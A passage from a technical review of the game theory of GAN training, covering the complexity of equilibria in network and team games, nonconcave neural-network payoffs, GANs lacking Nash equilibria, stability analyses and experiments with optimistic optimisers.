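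Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, proved that finding an exact equilibrium is CLS-complete even when every link is a coordination edge and every player has two actions. With no opponent to force the copies to agree, they designed a game with two kinds of equilibria. In one kind, the copies agree and give the answer directly. In the other, certain control players all choose pure actions, and those actions encode the answer to a separate search problem that leads to the same solution.

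| Links | Finding an equilibrium | Accuracy at which it is hard |
|---|---|---|
| All zero-sum | Polynomial time | Not hard, by linear programming |
| All coordination | CLS-complete | Exact equilibrium |
| Two teams, internal links in one | CLS-complete | Exponentially small ε |
| Two or more teams, internal links in at least two | PPAD-complete | ε like one over a power of the size |
| Arbitrary payoffs | PPAD-complete | Some constant ε |

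### Where MGAN fits

MGAN's published objective has the third pattern in the table. Its ten generators and its classifier form one team, linked by coordination edges, and the discriminator is their only opponent. In a finite game on this graph, finding an exact equilibrium would be CLS-hard in the worst case, but finding an ε-approximate one would take time on the order of 1/ε².

The hardness theorems apply to MGAN only by analogy. They concern families of finite games whose payoff tables encode difficult problems, while MGAN is one game with continuous strategies, and nothing suggests that it encodes such a problem. The fast algorithm does not apply to MGAN either, because it requires payoffs that are linear in each player's strategy.

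A calculation with the interaction matrix comes closer to a continuous game. Each of the twelve players chooses one number *x*ᵢ and has a curvature term −μ*x*ᵢ²/2 in its payoff, and the classifier and each generator both earn *c* times the product of their numbers. The zero-sum links with the discriminator cancel in *v*ᵀ*Hv*, whatever their strength. The coordination edges between the classifier and the ten generators form a star and contribute at most *c*√10‖*v*‖². If μ is more than about 3.2*c*, the game is strongly monotone and the contraction argument applies. A classification term with a small weight could therefore do little harm if the payoffs had enough curvature of their own.

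### A payoff that needs three players at once

One term of SquidGAN's objective depends on three networks at once. Christofferson and Yanez studied the simplest game with such a term. One player chooses *x* to raise the product *xyz*, and two others choose *y* and *z* to lower it. Doubling the first player's payoff does not change its best replies and makes the game zero-sum, with payoffs 2*xyz*, −*xyz* and −*xyz*.

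The swap identity still fails for the profiles (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0). Suppose the players start at (1, 0, 0) and each one switches alone to its strategy in (1, 1, 1). The product always has a zero factor, so their payoffs from these switches sum to 0. Now suppose they start at (1, 1, 1) and each one switches alone to its strategy in (1, 0, 0). The first player's strategy does not change, and it earns 2. The other two choose 0 and earn 0. The two sums are 0 and 2, but the identity requires them to add up to 0.

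The derivation of the identity fails because the first player's choice, *x*, sets the strength of the interaction between *y* and *z*. The players who choose *y* and *z* share an objective, so they form a team.

Christofferson and Yanez compared this game with the star-shaped one, in which the central player earns θφ + θψ. They tested two standard update orders, with players moving all at once or taking turns. They also varied the momentum, which adds a fixed multiple of a player's last move to its next one. Negative momentum takes back part of the last move. In the star-shaped game, the players reached equilibrium only when they took turns and used negative momentum. This is expected, because the star is equivalent to a two-player game and two-player games are known to behave this way.

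For the product game, they added a third update order, in which the maximiser moves first and the two minimisers then move together. With equal momentum for all three players, play did not reach the origin under any order. Typically two players ended at zero and the third settled elsewhere. With simultaneous updates, the third player was the maximiser. They say these end points are optimal for only two of the players and are therefore not Nash equilibria.

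Every point with *y* = *z* = 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because the product stays zero whatever any single player does. The same holds whenever two of the three numbers are zero, so the equilibria form all three coordinate axes, which meet at the origin.

A continuous-time version of the game shows how play can end on an axis. The quantities *x*² + *y*² and *x*² + *z*² stay constant, so from (1, 1, 1), *x* rises to √2 while *y* and *z* shrink to zero. If the minimisers' starting numbers differ in absolute value, the players generally circle forever.

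This changes what their largest experiment shows. They tried 20 momentum values between −1 and 1 for each player under each of the three orders, in 24,000 runs of 100,000 steps, and measured how far each run ended from the origin. When the maximiser moved first, more combinations ended close to the origin, including many in which the maximiser had negative momentum. But a large distance can mean either that a run never settled or that it settled on another equilibrium, so the comparison does not rank the orders by how reliably they converge.

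The SquidGAN paper includes a test on six clusters of points, each with its own class. After 180,000 steps, SquidGAN's samples formed much tighter clusters than Triple-GAN's, although this could also mean that the generator covered too little of each cluster. The paper does not claim that SquidGAN performs better or prove that it converges. SquidGAN violates the conditions in a second way, since its generator and classifier both gain when the classifier labels generated samples correctly.

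Cooperative links can imitate three-way payoffs. To prove their result for two teams, Anagnostides and colleagues first built a game with products of three players' strategies and then removed the products. A product can be written in terms of cubes, as in

$$6xyz=(x+y+z)^3-(x+y)^3-(y+z)^3-(x+z)^3+x^3+y^3+z^3.$$

They approximated cubes of this kind by many tangent lines and added variables that select the right tangent. The new objective contains only products of two variables, so players again interact only in pairs, and some of these links are cooperative.

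### Games that move between states

In a Markov game, the players' payoffs depend on the current state, and their actions influence the next state. Park and colleagues give the example of a fashion game in which players wear light or dark colours. Conformists want to match their neighbours and the current trend, and rebels want to differ from both. In each round, the choice of one influencer, picked at random from several, shifts the trend.

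An influencer's choice affects every other player's future payoffs through the trend. Total payoffs, including future ones, can therefore split over links only if each influencer is linked to everyone else. Park and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary in general when there are more than two players. Several players who are linked to all others can affect the next state, but only through a weighted sum of their separate effects, as if one of them were picked at random each time to influence it.

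In a game that never ends, where each round counts half as much as the one before, a stationary strategy depends only on the current state, not on the round number. Park and colleagues prove that finding an approximate stationary equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-hard if the network contains a triangle or a path with three links, even when every state's payoffs sum to zero. Coarse correlated equilibria, which are easy to find in one-shot games, are equally hard to find here.

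The proof uses the passive third player again. This player no longer breaks the network structure, because Park and colleagues start from a hard two-player game in which the players take turns. When player 1 moves, both payoffs, *r*₁ and *r*₂, depend only on player 1's action. Player 1 can then lose *r*₂ to player 2 on one link and earn *r*₁ + *r*₂ from the passive player on another. Every link is zero-sum, and both players keep their original payoffs. When player 2 moves, the roles swap, so the passive player is linked to both players and the network is a triangle.

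A connected network with neither a triangle nor a path of three links is a star. If there are at least three players, only the centre can influence the next state. The centre has the same value in every equilibrium, like the middle player in the chain of matching-pennies games. We can therefore compute that value by working backwards from a distant future, and the errors shrink with each round. In other networks, the values of future states can depend on which equilibrium the players choose in those states, so this calculation may not converge.

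The difficulty disappears if strategies may change over time. With a finite number of rounds, the last round is an ordinary network game in each state. We solve it, add the resulting values to the payoffs of the round before, and continue backwards. The total error is at most the sum of the errors in the individual rounds. This also gives approximate equilibria of endless games with discounting, because distant rounds count for little. If each round counts half as much as the one before, the rounds after the first 20 together have less than a millionth of the total weight.

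*Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (Kalogiannis and Panageas, 2023) reaches a similar result by extending the collapse of coarse correlated equilibria. The collapse holds if a single player controls the transition in each state, although the controller and the network may differ between states. In general it fails with two or more controllers per state. The networks of Park and colleagues avoid this problem because their controllers' influences are additive.

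All these methods solve many separate games. In September 2026, Ma proved that players can instead adjust their strategies for all rounds at once. They use optimistic multiplicative weights with an entropy term, and each link keeps a running estimate of its future payoffs, which changes slowly enough for the strategies to follow. With *N* players, *H* rounds and at most *A* actions each, the last iterate is an ε-approximate equilibrium after about

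$$\frac{N^2H^3\log A}{\varepsilon}$$

iterations, ignoring constants and logarithms. All players must know the payoffs and transition probabilities and see each other's current strategies.

The formula ignores large factors. For three players, five rounds, two actions and ε = 0.01, it gives about 78,000 iterations, but the bound in the proof is more than 100 million. Ma tested games of this size with two states, averaging over ten random games, and ran up to 20 million iterations at the lowest temperature. The method reached about the same accuracy as solving the game backwards one state at a time, with a similar number of strategy updates.

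## Neural networks: concave in distributions, not in weights

The convergence theorems don't cover GANs whose players are neural networks, even when the objective is exactly a network zero-sum game. The theorems require each player's payoff to be concave in the variables that player adjusts. GAN training adjusts network weights, and the payoffs are generally not concave in those weights.

### One GAN, two kinds of strategy

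In BiGAN's published objective, the discriminator sits at the centre of a star and faces an encoder and a generator. Suppose there are finitely many possible pairs *u* of an image and a vector. Let *q*_E(*u*) be the probability that the encoder produces the pair *u*, and *q*_G(*u*) the probability that the generator does. The objective is then

$$V=\sum_u q_E(u)\log D(u)+\sum_u q_G(u)\log(1-D(u)).$$

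The encoder's and generator's payoffs are linear in their own distributions. The discriminator's payoff is concave in its outputs, because the second derivative with respect to *D*(*u*) is

$$-\frac{q_E(u)}{D(u)^2}-\frac{q_G(u)}{(1-D(u))^2}\le 0.$$

If the encoder and generator may randomise, any mixture of two permitted distributions is also permitted, so their strategy sets are convex. BiGAN is therefore a concave network zero-sum game when its players choose distributions and functions. If we also keep the outputs of *D* slightly away from 0 and 1 so that the logarithms stay finite, an equilibrium exists and averages of no-regret play approach an equilibrium. The exponential rates for strongly concave payoffs don't apply, because two of the three players have linear payoffs.

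A network with a single weight is enough to lose concavity. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2021), in *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent*, discuss a small Wasserstein GAN whose real samples are squares of normally distributed numbers. Let those numbers have variance 1. The generator multiplies standard normal noise by a weight *a* and squares the result, and the discriminator gives a sample *x* the score *vx*. With a penalty on *v* in place of the usual limit on the discriminator's slope, the objective is

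$$V=(1-a^2)\,v-\tfrac12v^2.$$

The generator's payoff is −*V*, which equals *a*²*v* plus terms the generator cannot influence. This payoff is linear in *a*², the average size of the generator's samples, but not concave in *a*. When *v* = 1, the term *a*²*v* equals 1 at both *a* = −1 and *a* = 1, but 0 at their midpoint, *a* = 0.

This example has two properties that are impossible in a concave zero-sum game with two players. First, the average of two equilibria is not an equilibrium. The weights *a* = 1 and *a* = −1 both reproduce the data exactly, and each forms an equilibrium with *v* = 0, but their average, *a* = 0, outputs zero for every input. Second, a point where all gradients are zero need not be an equilibrium. Both gradients are zero at *a* = 0, *v* = 1, although *a* = 0 is the generator's worst possible reply to *v* = 1.

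### Why bounded weights do not guarantee an equilibrium

Kadan and Fu argue that weights are "practically compact", meaning that they stay within a closed and bounded range, and infer from their Proposition 1 that a GAN has a Nash equilibrium. But Proposition 1 is about concave games, and compactness does not guarantee an equilibrium without concavity.

The usual existence proof shows that there is a profile in which every strategy is a best reply to the others. As the opponents' strategies change, a player's best reply may switch from one strategy to a distant one. If the payoff is concave in the player's own strategy, every strategy between the two is also a best reply at the switch. Without concavity, the strategies in between may not be best replies, and the game may have no equilibrium because the only candidate uses one of them.

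This failure occurs in the game where two players pick numbers between −1 and 1 and the second pays the first the square of the distance between them. The first player's best reply is 1 when the second player's number is negative and −1 when it is positive. When it is 0, both −1 and 1 are best replies, but nothing between them is. If 0 were also a best reply, both players choosing 0 would be an equilibrium. If the first player instead tosses a fair coin to choose between −1 and 1, the second does best at 0, and neither can gain by switching. In a GAN, the counterpart of this coin toss is a mixture of several networks rather than a single set of weights.

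*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) uses the same game on the interval from 0 to 1 as its example of a bounded problem without a solution. It also proves that deciding whether a smooth two-player zero-sum game has even an approximate solution is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general test for one.

### GANs without a Nash equilibrium

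The squared-distance game is artificial, but ordinary GANs can also lack a Nash equilibrium. In *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) take data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ > 1. Their generator is linear and cannot match the data, because a limit on its weights keeps the standard deviation of its samples at 1 or below. They prove that no Nash equilibrium exists for the original GAN, for a wide family of related objectives, or for two kinds of Wasserstein GAN.

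We can check the claim by hand for a one-dimensional Wasserstein GAN. The generator outputs *wz* + *u*, where *z* is standard normal noise and |*w*| ≤ 1, and the discriminator's scores for any two samples may differ by at most the distance between them.

1. In any equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, the generator's strategy must be the best one to announce in advance. Here that means *w* = 1 or −1 and *u* = 0, which brings its samples as close to the data as possible.
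2. The real samples are more spread out than the generated ones. The discriminator's best reply is therefore a score that rises at the maximum rate in both directions from zero, which is |*x*| plus a constant.
3. Against this score, the generator gains by moving all its samples to one side. Their average score is 0.80 at *u* = 0 and 1.17 at *u* = 1.

So the only candidate for an equilibrium fails. It still fails if *u* is restricted to a bounded range, because even a small shift is profitable. The cause is again a lack of concavity, since the generator's payoff against the score |*x*| is convex in *u*.

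The reverse case, where σ < 1 and the generator's standard deviation must be at least 1, does have an equilibrium. The discriminator's best score is −|*x*|, and the generator does best by staying centred with a standard deviation of 1. An equilibrium also exists whenever the generator can reproduce the data exactly, in which case the discriminator gives every sample the same score. Farnia and Ozdaglar argue that GAN generators can rarely do this in practice, because methods that stabilise training also restrict the generator.

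They also trained three standard GANs on handwritten digits and on photographs of celebrities for 200,000 generator steps, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for 10,000 more. In all six cases the generator's loss fell quickly while its images deteriorated, so training had not stopped at an equilibrium. The test cannot show whether an equilibrium existed elsewhere.

Farnia and Ozdaglar propose a weaker target, the proximal equilibrium. They replace the objective by

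$$V^{\text{prox}}(G,D)=\max_{\tilde D}\; V(G,\tilde D)-\lVert\tilde D-D\rVert^2,$$

so that a generator that considers a change must reckon with a discriminator that can adjust in reply, at a cost that grows with the size of the adjustment. They prove that the best generator of a Wasserstein GAN always belongs to such an equilibrium. Both this theorem and the non-existence theorem are for one generator and one discriminator. Non-existence carries over to larger networks at least in the simplest case, where a third player cannot influence the other two.

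### Weights that circle or get stuck

Even if an equilibrium exists, training may not find it. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) studies hidden bilinear games, in which a nonlinear function maps each player's weights to a strategy in a bilinear zero-sum game.

Take matching pennies again, and let each player show heads with a probability equal to the logistic function of a single weight. Call the weights *a* and *b*. When both players move continuously along their gradients,

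$$\cosh a+\cosh b$$

never changes. The weights therefore go round a closed curve for ever, unless they start at the equilibrium (0, 0), where both players toss fair coins.

The general proof uses the fact that a player with a single output can only move its weights along one curve, the path of steepest increase of that output. The opponent affects only the speed and direction of movement along the curve. Each player's output therefore identifies its weights, and the two outputs describe the whole game. For two actions per player and a safe starting point, Flokas and colleagues find a conserved quantity like the one above and prove that every orbit is periodic. A starting point is safe if each player's curve passes through the output it needs at equilibrium. The time averages of the outputs converge to the equilibrium, but those of the weights may not.

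With more actions, as in rock-paper-scissors, the motion can be more complicated, but with logistic outputs it repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to where it began, for almost every starting point. Finite steps make things worse because, with logistic outputs, the conserved quantity is convex in the weights, so a straight step along the tangent to a level curve never ends inside that curve.

An unsafe start can lead to a point that is not an equilibrium of the hidden game. In matching pennies, for example, both outputs must be 1/2 at equilibrium. Suppose the first player's network is at a local minimum where its output is 0.3, and the second player's is at one where its output is 0.7. The first player wants the coins to differ and the second wants them to match, so both would gain by lowering their outputs. Neither network can do so by a small change of weights, so both stay where they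 are.

To show that such a point attracts nearby points, Flokas and colleagues use the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the players' movements with respect to the weights. Where both outputs are stationary, the off-diagonal blocks are zero. Each remaining block is the curvature of one player's output multiplied by a number that depends on how far the other's output is from equilibrium. In the example both products are negative, so players that start close enough to the false solution converge to it. This happens because each network has a bad local optimum, which the theorems for concave games exclude.

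### How hard it is to find even a local solution

Since a full equilibrium may not exist, we could look for a local solution instead. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis call a point an (ε, δ)-local solution if neither player can improve its payoff by ε or more with a move of length at most δ. If the objective's slope is at most *G* and changes at a rate of at most *L*, such points always exist when δ is below √(2ε/*L*), and every point is one when δ is below ε/*G*. For *G* = *L* = 1 and ε = 0.01, the two thresholds are about 0.14 and 0.01.

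Finding a local solution is PPAD-complete when δ is near the upper threshold. Daskalakis and colleagues prove this in three steps:

1. They start from a discrete version of the search for a fixed point of a continuous map on a cube with *d* dimensions. Every point of a grid carries *d* of 2*d* colours, and the task is to find a point whose surroundings show all of them.
2. They let each player choose a grid point, and use the colours to decide in which direction each player wants to move. Constraints that couple the two choices ensure that play can only settle at a solution of the colouring problem.
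3. They fill in the space between the grid points so smoothly that the objective has well-behaved gradients everywhere.

They also prove, without any assumption about complexity classes, that an algorithm that can only query values and gradients of the objective needs a number of queries exponential in *d*, even when ε, δ, *G* and *L* are moderate. Ordinary minimisation needs only on the order of *L*/ε queries, because each descent step lowers the function and a bounded function can decrease only by a limited amount. With two opponents there is no such measure of progress, because one player's steps raise the objective while the other's lower it.

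The coupling makes this a doubtful model of GANs, since one network's weights do not limit which weights another may use. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) gives further reason for doubt by proving PPAD-hardness even when the objective is linear in each player's strategy, if the two players face different constraints. A linear program solves such a game when the strategy sets are separate, so the hardness here comes entirely from the constraints.

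Results from 2026 close this gap. Each team in the two-team games of Anagnostides and colleagues can be treated as a single player whose strategy lists the choices of all its members. The two players then have separate, bounded strategy sets, and the objective is nonconvex for one and nonconcave for the other. The equilibria among the individual members are exactly the points where simultaneous gradient steps stop, and finding them approximately is PPAD-complete. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) proves CLS-hardness for separate constraints in only two dimensions.

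Hardness carries over to any number of players, because a two-player game is a network with one link. These are worst-case results about objectives designed to be difficult, so they do not show that any particular GAN is hard to train.

### Games that are concave underneath

The one-weight Wasserstein GAN is not concave in *a*, but it trains well. If both players follow their gradients continuously, then *a* changes at the rate 2*av* and *v* at the rate 1 − *a*² − *v*. Define

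$$\Phi=\tfrac14\left(a^2-1-\ln a^2\right)+\tfrac12v^2,$$

which is zero at the two equilibria and positive everywhere else. Its rate of change is −*v*², so it falls until the players reach an equilibrium. It is infinite at *a* = 0, so a generator that starts with a positive weight stays positive and ends at 1, while one that starts with a negative weight ends at −1. Without the penalty *v*²/2, Φ stays constant and the players circle.

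Flokas and colleagues prove this for a class they call hidden convex-concave games. The players' outputs play a game that is convex for the minimiser and concave for the maximiser, and each output depends on its own group of weights. The energy function adds up, over all outputs, the integral

$$\int_{f_k^*}^{f_k}\frac{z-f_k^*}{\lVert\nabla f_k\rVert^2}\,dz,$$

where *f*ₖ is the current output, *f*ₖ\* is its equilibrium value, and the gradient is with respect to the weights at the point of the path where the output is *z*. If the gradients had length 1, this would be half the squared distance to the equilibrium. Dividing by their squared length corrects for the fact that the same push moves some outputs faster than others.

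They prove that the outputs converge from every safe start if the hidden game is strictly convex for one player or strictly concave for the other. If the game is neither, adding a small quadratic penalty on the outputs makes them converge exponentially fast, and the equilibrium moves only slightly if the penalty is small enough. In a simulation of the original GAN objective with four possible data points, the energy fell steadily while the ordinary distance to the equilibrium sometimes rose.

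Their theorem has two players, and in 2019 they had listed network zero-sum games among the open questions. The energy function itself extends to any graph. Let every player in a network zero-sum game control some of the outputs, and let its payoff be concave in them. The gradient lengths cancel when we differentiate, which leaves

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt}=\sum_i\langle\nabla_{f_i}p_i(f),\,f_i-f_i^*\rangle\le\sum_i\langle\nabla_{f_i}p_i(f^*),\,f_i-f_i^*\rangle\le 0,$$

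where *f*ᵢ now stands for all the outputs of player *i*. The first inequality holds because the game is monotone in the outputs, and the second because no player can gain by leaving the equilibrium *f*\*. So Φ never rises, even if the graph contains a triangle. It falls all the way to zero if all the hidden payoffs are strongly concave, and in a linear hidden game with an equilibrium inside the permitted range it is constant, as in two-player matching pennies.

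Real networks do not give each output its own weights. If player *i*'s outputs share weights, the squared gradient lengths become a matrix *K*ᵢ, whose entries measure how far a change made for one output also moves another. If this matrix stays constant during training and is invertible, the energy

$$\tfrac12\sum_i\,(f_i-f_i^*)^{\top}K_i^{-1}(f_i-f_i^*)$$

has the same derivative, and the argument still works. In the theory of very wide networks the matrix hardly changes, which makes width a natural place to look for guarantees. Flokas and colleagues had already suggested drawing on results about networks with far more weights than they need.

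The argument applies to a discriminator, because its payoff is concave in the scores it outputs. It does not apply to an ordinary generator. The game is linear in the probabilities of the different images, but a generator outputs images, and its payoff is concave in an image only if the discriminator's score is. If the score has two peaks, training moves a generated sample near the lower peak up to that peak and leaves it there. A generator that adjusted probabilities directly would move some probability to the higher peak. Wide layers do not remove this difference, which is one reason a GAN with a concave objective over distributions can still collapse onto a few kinds of image.

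### Eigenvalues close to an equilibrium

The Jacobian at an equilibrium can be enough to determine whether training that starts nearby stays close and converges. If all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, training from nearby points converges exponentially in continuous time. If any has a positive real part, training from almost all nearby points moves away at first. If the largest real part is zero, the Jacobian alone is inconclusive.

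The Dirac GAN, with generator position *g* and discriminator slope θ, has its equilibrium at *g* = θ = 0. Under the original loss, *g* changes at rate θ/2 and θ at rate −*g*/2 near the equilibrium. The eigenvalues are ±*i*/2, so the players circle the equilibrium, and finite steps move them away from it.

Now subtract γ/2 times the squared slope of the discriminator's score from the discriminator's payoff. The slope is θ everywhere, so θ now changes at the rate −*g*/2 − γθ, and the eigenvalues solve

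$$\lambda^2+\gamma\lambda+\tfrac14=0.$$

| Penalty γ | Eigenvalues | Motion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5*i* | Circles |
| 0.1 | −0.05 ± 0.50*i* | Slow inward spiral |
| 1 | −0.5 (twice) | Fastest approach, no rotation |
| 10 | −0.025 and −9.97 | Very slow approach, no rotation |

The penalty damps the oscillations as friction damps a pendulum, and convergence is slow if the penalty is either too weak or too strong. With gradient steps of size η, each eigenvalue λ becomes 1 + ηλ, and its modulus must be below 1 for the steps to converge. For γ = 0.1, this means η must be below 0.4.

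The penalty must pull the discriminator's slope towards zero, because the slope is zero at the equilibrium. The usual gradient penalty for Wasserstein GANs, which also makes the game no longer zero-sum, pulls the slope towards 1. In the Dirac GAN, this pushes θ away from the equilibrium in either direction.

Must every network in a larger GAN have a penalty? In the linear three-player example with one number each, suppose that only player 1 loses γ*x*₁²/2. The characteristic polynomial becomes

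$$\lambda^3+\gamma\lambda^2+3\lambda+\gamma.$$

By the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, all roots of a cubic λ³ + *a*λ² + *b*λ + *c* with positive coefficients have negative real parts exactly when *ab* > *c*. Here 3γ > γ, so any positive penalty on one player makes all three converge. More generally, in a linear network zero-sum game, the real part of each eigenvalue is −γ times the penalised player's share of the eigenvector's squared length, so a rotation persists only if that player's component of the eigenvector is zero.

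### A penalty that looks back in time

Nowinowski and Krawiec damp the rotation from the generator's side by pulling it towards a running average of its own past weights. For the Dirac GAN, their analysis has three variables: the generator *g*, the discriminator θ and the averaged generator *m*, which is a memory and not a third player. Let η_G and η_D be the two networks' learning rates, η_m the rate at which the average follows the generator, *c* the strength of the interaction, and α the weight of the pull. With θ's sign chosen as above and the variables in the order (θ, *g*, *m*), the Jacobian is

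$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0 & -\eta_D c & 0\\ \eta_G c & -\eta_G\alpha & \eta_G\alpha\\ 0 & \eta_m & -\eta_m\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are the roots of

$$\lambda^3+(\eta_G\alpha+\eta_m)\lambda^2+\eta_D\eta_G c^2\lambda+\eta_D\eta_G\eta_m c^2.$$

If α = 0, this factors into (λ + η_m)(λ² + η_Dη_G*c*²). The average then trails behind two players who circle for ever. If α > 0, the Routh–Hurwitz condition reduces to

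$$\eta_D\eta_G^2c^2\alpha>0,$$

which always holds, so the equilibrium is locally stable for every choice of learning rates.

The cubic determines the speed of convergence as well as stability. With α, *c* and both learning rates set to 1, η_m = 0.001 (a decay rate of 0.999) gives a slowest eigenvalue of about −0.001, and a tenfold reduction in distance takes about 2,300 units of time. If η_m = 0.1, the slowest eigenvalue is about −0.11, and the same reduction takes about 20. The generator cannot settle before its average does. If the average moves fast, however, the generator stays close to it and is pulled toward it only weakly.

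Nowinowski and Krawiec prove stability only for one generator and one discriminator, but their idea also works in linear network zero-sum games with any number of players. Suppose that all players have a learning rate of 1 and that player 1 is pulled towards its average *m*. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\sum_i\lVert x_i\rVert^2+\frac{\alpha}{\eta_m}\lVert m\rVert^2\right)=-2\alpha\lVert x_1-m\rVert^2,$$

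because the players' interactions cancel. The energy falls until player 1 stops moving, which ends every rotation in which it takes part. Unlike a penalty on the size of a strategy, this pull vanishes at every equilibrium. In the three-player example, which has a whole line of equilibria, play can therefore settle anywhere on the line, while a penalty on *x*₁ selects the origin.

### A GAN with exactly solvable training

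Local analyses usually ignore the randomness of training on samples. *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments* (Bond and Doğan, 2026) includes this randomness in a model simple enough to solve. A real sample has *n* coordinates, but apart from noise it varies only along *d* hidden directions. The generator is linear and has *d* directions of its own, which it should align with the real ones. The discriminator also has *d* directions and scores a sample by its squared length along them. Each training step uses one real and one generated sample.

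As *n* grows, the overlaps between the three sets of directions follow a deterministic differential equation, with an error of order 1/√*n*. This equation depends on the data only through the average products of their hidden coordinates, because the discriminator is quadratic. Data with several classes therefore produce the same training path as data from a single bell curve if those averages agree.

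At a perfect generator, the discriminator is aligned with neither the real directions nor the generated ones. Let *s* be the strength of the signal along one direction, τ and τ′ the learning rates of the discriminator and generator, and ν the square of the noise variance. When the generator uses the correct signal strengths and noise, small misalignments of the discriminator evolve according to

$$\begin{pmatrix}\tau(s-\tau\nu) & -\tau s\\ \tau s & (\tau'-\tau)s-\tau^2\nu\end{pmatrix}.$$

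Stability requires the sum of the diagonal entries, τ′*s* − 2τ²ν, to be negative. Without noise the sum is positive, so a perfect generator would be unstable at every signal strength. Noise has the same effect here as the gradient penalty in the Dirac GAN, because random steps reduce any alignment that the discriminator builds up.

Too much noise prevents learning altogether, since the discriminator then never picks up the signal. For training to leave a completely wrong generator and remain at a perfect one, the signal must satisfy

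$$\tau\nu<s<\frac{2\tau^2\nu}{\tau'}.$$

With τ = 0.5, τ′ = 0.1 and ν = 1, this is the range from 0.5 to 5.

Stability also depends on the signal strengths the generator assumes. With the same rates, a direction of true strength 1.8 is stable only if the generator gives it a strength of at least 0.86. Bond and Doğan use true strengths of 0.8 and 1.8 and generator strengths of 0.5 and 2.1. This setup is stable when the larger values are paired and unstable when the generator's strengths are swapped, because the direction of true strength 1.8 then gets a generator strength of only 0.5. When the generator's strengths are rotated gradually from the first arrangement to the second, stability is lost at about 34 degrees.

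The model has one generator and one discriminator, and its stability conditions hold only close to the equilibrium. Bond and Doğan present the mechanisms as hypotheses to test in deeper networks.

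## What GAN experiments show

Kadan and Fu ran their experiments on random matrix games with 3 to 100 players and did not train any neural networks, yet they conclude that the results "shed some light" on why GANs with more than two networks manage to converge. Experiments on trained GANs give fairly good evidence that optimistic updates improve the samples. There is much less evidence that the networks converge, because almost everyone measured only sample quality.

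### Optimistic training with two networks

Daskalakis and colleagues began with a Wasserstein GAN small enough to plot. The real samples come from a normal distribution centred at (3, 4), the generator shifts its noise by a vector θ, and the discriminator is linear. This is again matching pennies with unlimited biases, but in two dimensions and with the generator's equilibrium at (3, 4). With the discriminator's weights capped at 10, plain gradient steps settled into a cycle around the equilibrium. A gradient penalty, momentum and extra discriminator steps at best narrowed the cycle. Optimistic steps reached the equilibrium and remained stable with gradients estimated from batches of 50 or 200 samples.

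Daskalakis and colleagues' second test used six-letter DNA sequences. There are only 4,096 such sequences, and they generated the data from a known distribution, so they could compare a generator's output directly with the true distribution. They used 40,000 sequences, held out a tenth, and trained 50 GANs for every combination of optimiser and learning rate. When they picked the learning rate and stopping point by the discriminator's loss on the held-out data, optimistic updates gave a lower Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution than plain gradient steps, momentum or adaptive step sizes.

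Image GANs usually train with Adam, an optimiser that sets each weight's step from running averages of that weight's gradient and squared gradient. Daskalakis and colleagues made an optimistic version, which takes twice the current Adam step and subtracts the previous one. It gave the best results on the DNA task when they judged the networks at the end of training. On CIFAR-10 it reached a higher Inception Score than ordinary Adam within a few epochs (passes through the data).

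Wasserstein GANs commonly take five discriminator steps for every generator step. Optimistic updates did better with one, on both the DNA and the image data, while ordinary Adam did badly with one. Optimistic updates may do better this way because they rely on the last gradient being a good guide to the next, and it becomes a worse guide if the opponent moves five times in between. Taking one discriminator step also cuts the total number of network updates per generator step from six to two.

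Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, tried averaging, extragradient steps and a variant that saves computation by reusing the previous extrapolated gradient. Without limits on the weights, this variant is the same as optimistic ascent. On CIFAR-10, they report Inception Scores and Fréchet Inception Distances 4–6% better than those of a 2018 GAN by Miyato and colleagues. Because this compares two different systems, it does not isolate the effect of the update rule. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) isolates this effect better by comparing Adam with and without an added extragradient step, on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of celebrities. The extra step improved the scores and kept them steady, while without it they tended to drop noticeably later in training.

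These gains came in games that the theorems do not cover. Both the CIFAR-10 result of Daskalakis and colleagues and the best result of Gidel and colleagues used a gradient penalty, so the payoffs did not sum to zero. Kadan and Fu also assume one step size for every player, while Adam adjusts the step size for each weight throughout training. The theory suggested a useful change to the optimiser, but it does not explain how well the change worked on images.

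### Taking turns

Gidel and colleagues also point out that plain gradient steps behave differently when the players take turns. Kadan and Fu's divergence theorem assumes that everyone moves at once, but GAN training often updates one network and then lets the next respond to the new weights. In matching pennies with unlimited biases *u* and *v*, taking turns keeps

$$u^2+v^2+\eta uv$$

constant. With η = 0.1 and a start at *u* = 1, *v* = 0, the players stay between 0.97 and 1.03 from the equilibrium for ever, whereas simultaneous steps took them to 1.37 in one lap.

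The same thing happens in the three-player example, where each player controls one number. Each turn shifts one player's number by an amount that depends only on the other two, and such a shift preserves volume. The eigenvalues of a full round therefore multiply to 1. One of them is 1, for the line of equilibria, and for small steps the other two are a complex conjugate pair, so they must also have modulus 1. Play circles the line without converging to it or diverging from it. This may partly explain why GANs can train for a long time without optimism, although this mechanism does not make them converge.

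### Newer optimisers

By 2021 optimistic methods had become a baseline for new methods. *Solving a class of non-convex min-max games using adaptive momentum methods* (2021) compares a new method, ADAM³, with an optimistic method that has adaptive step sizes. On CIFAR-10, with small networks and 40,000 iterations, ADAM³ had the higher Inception Score throughout.

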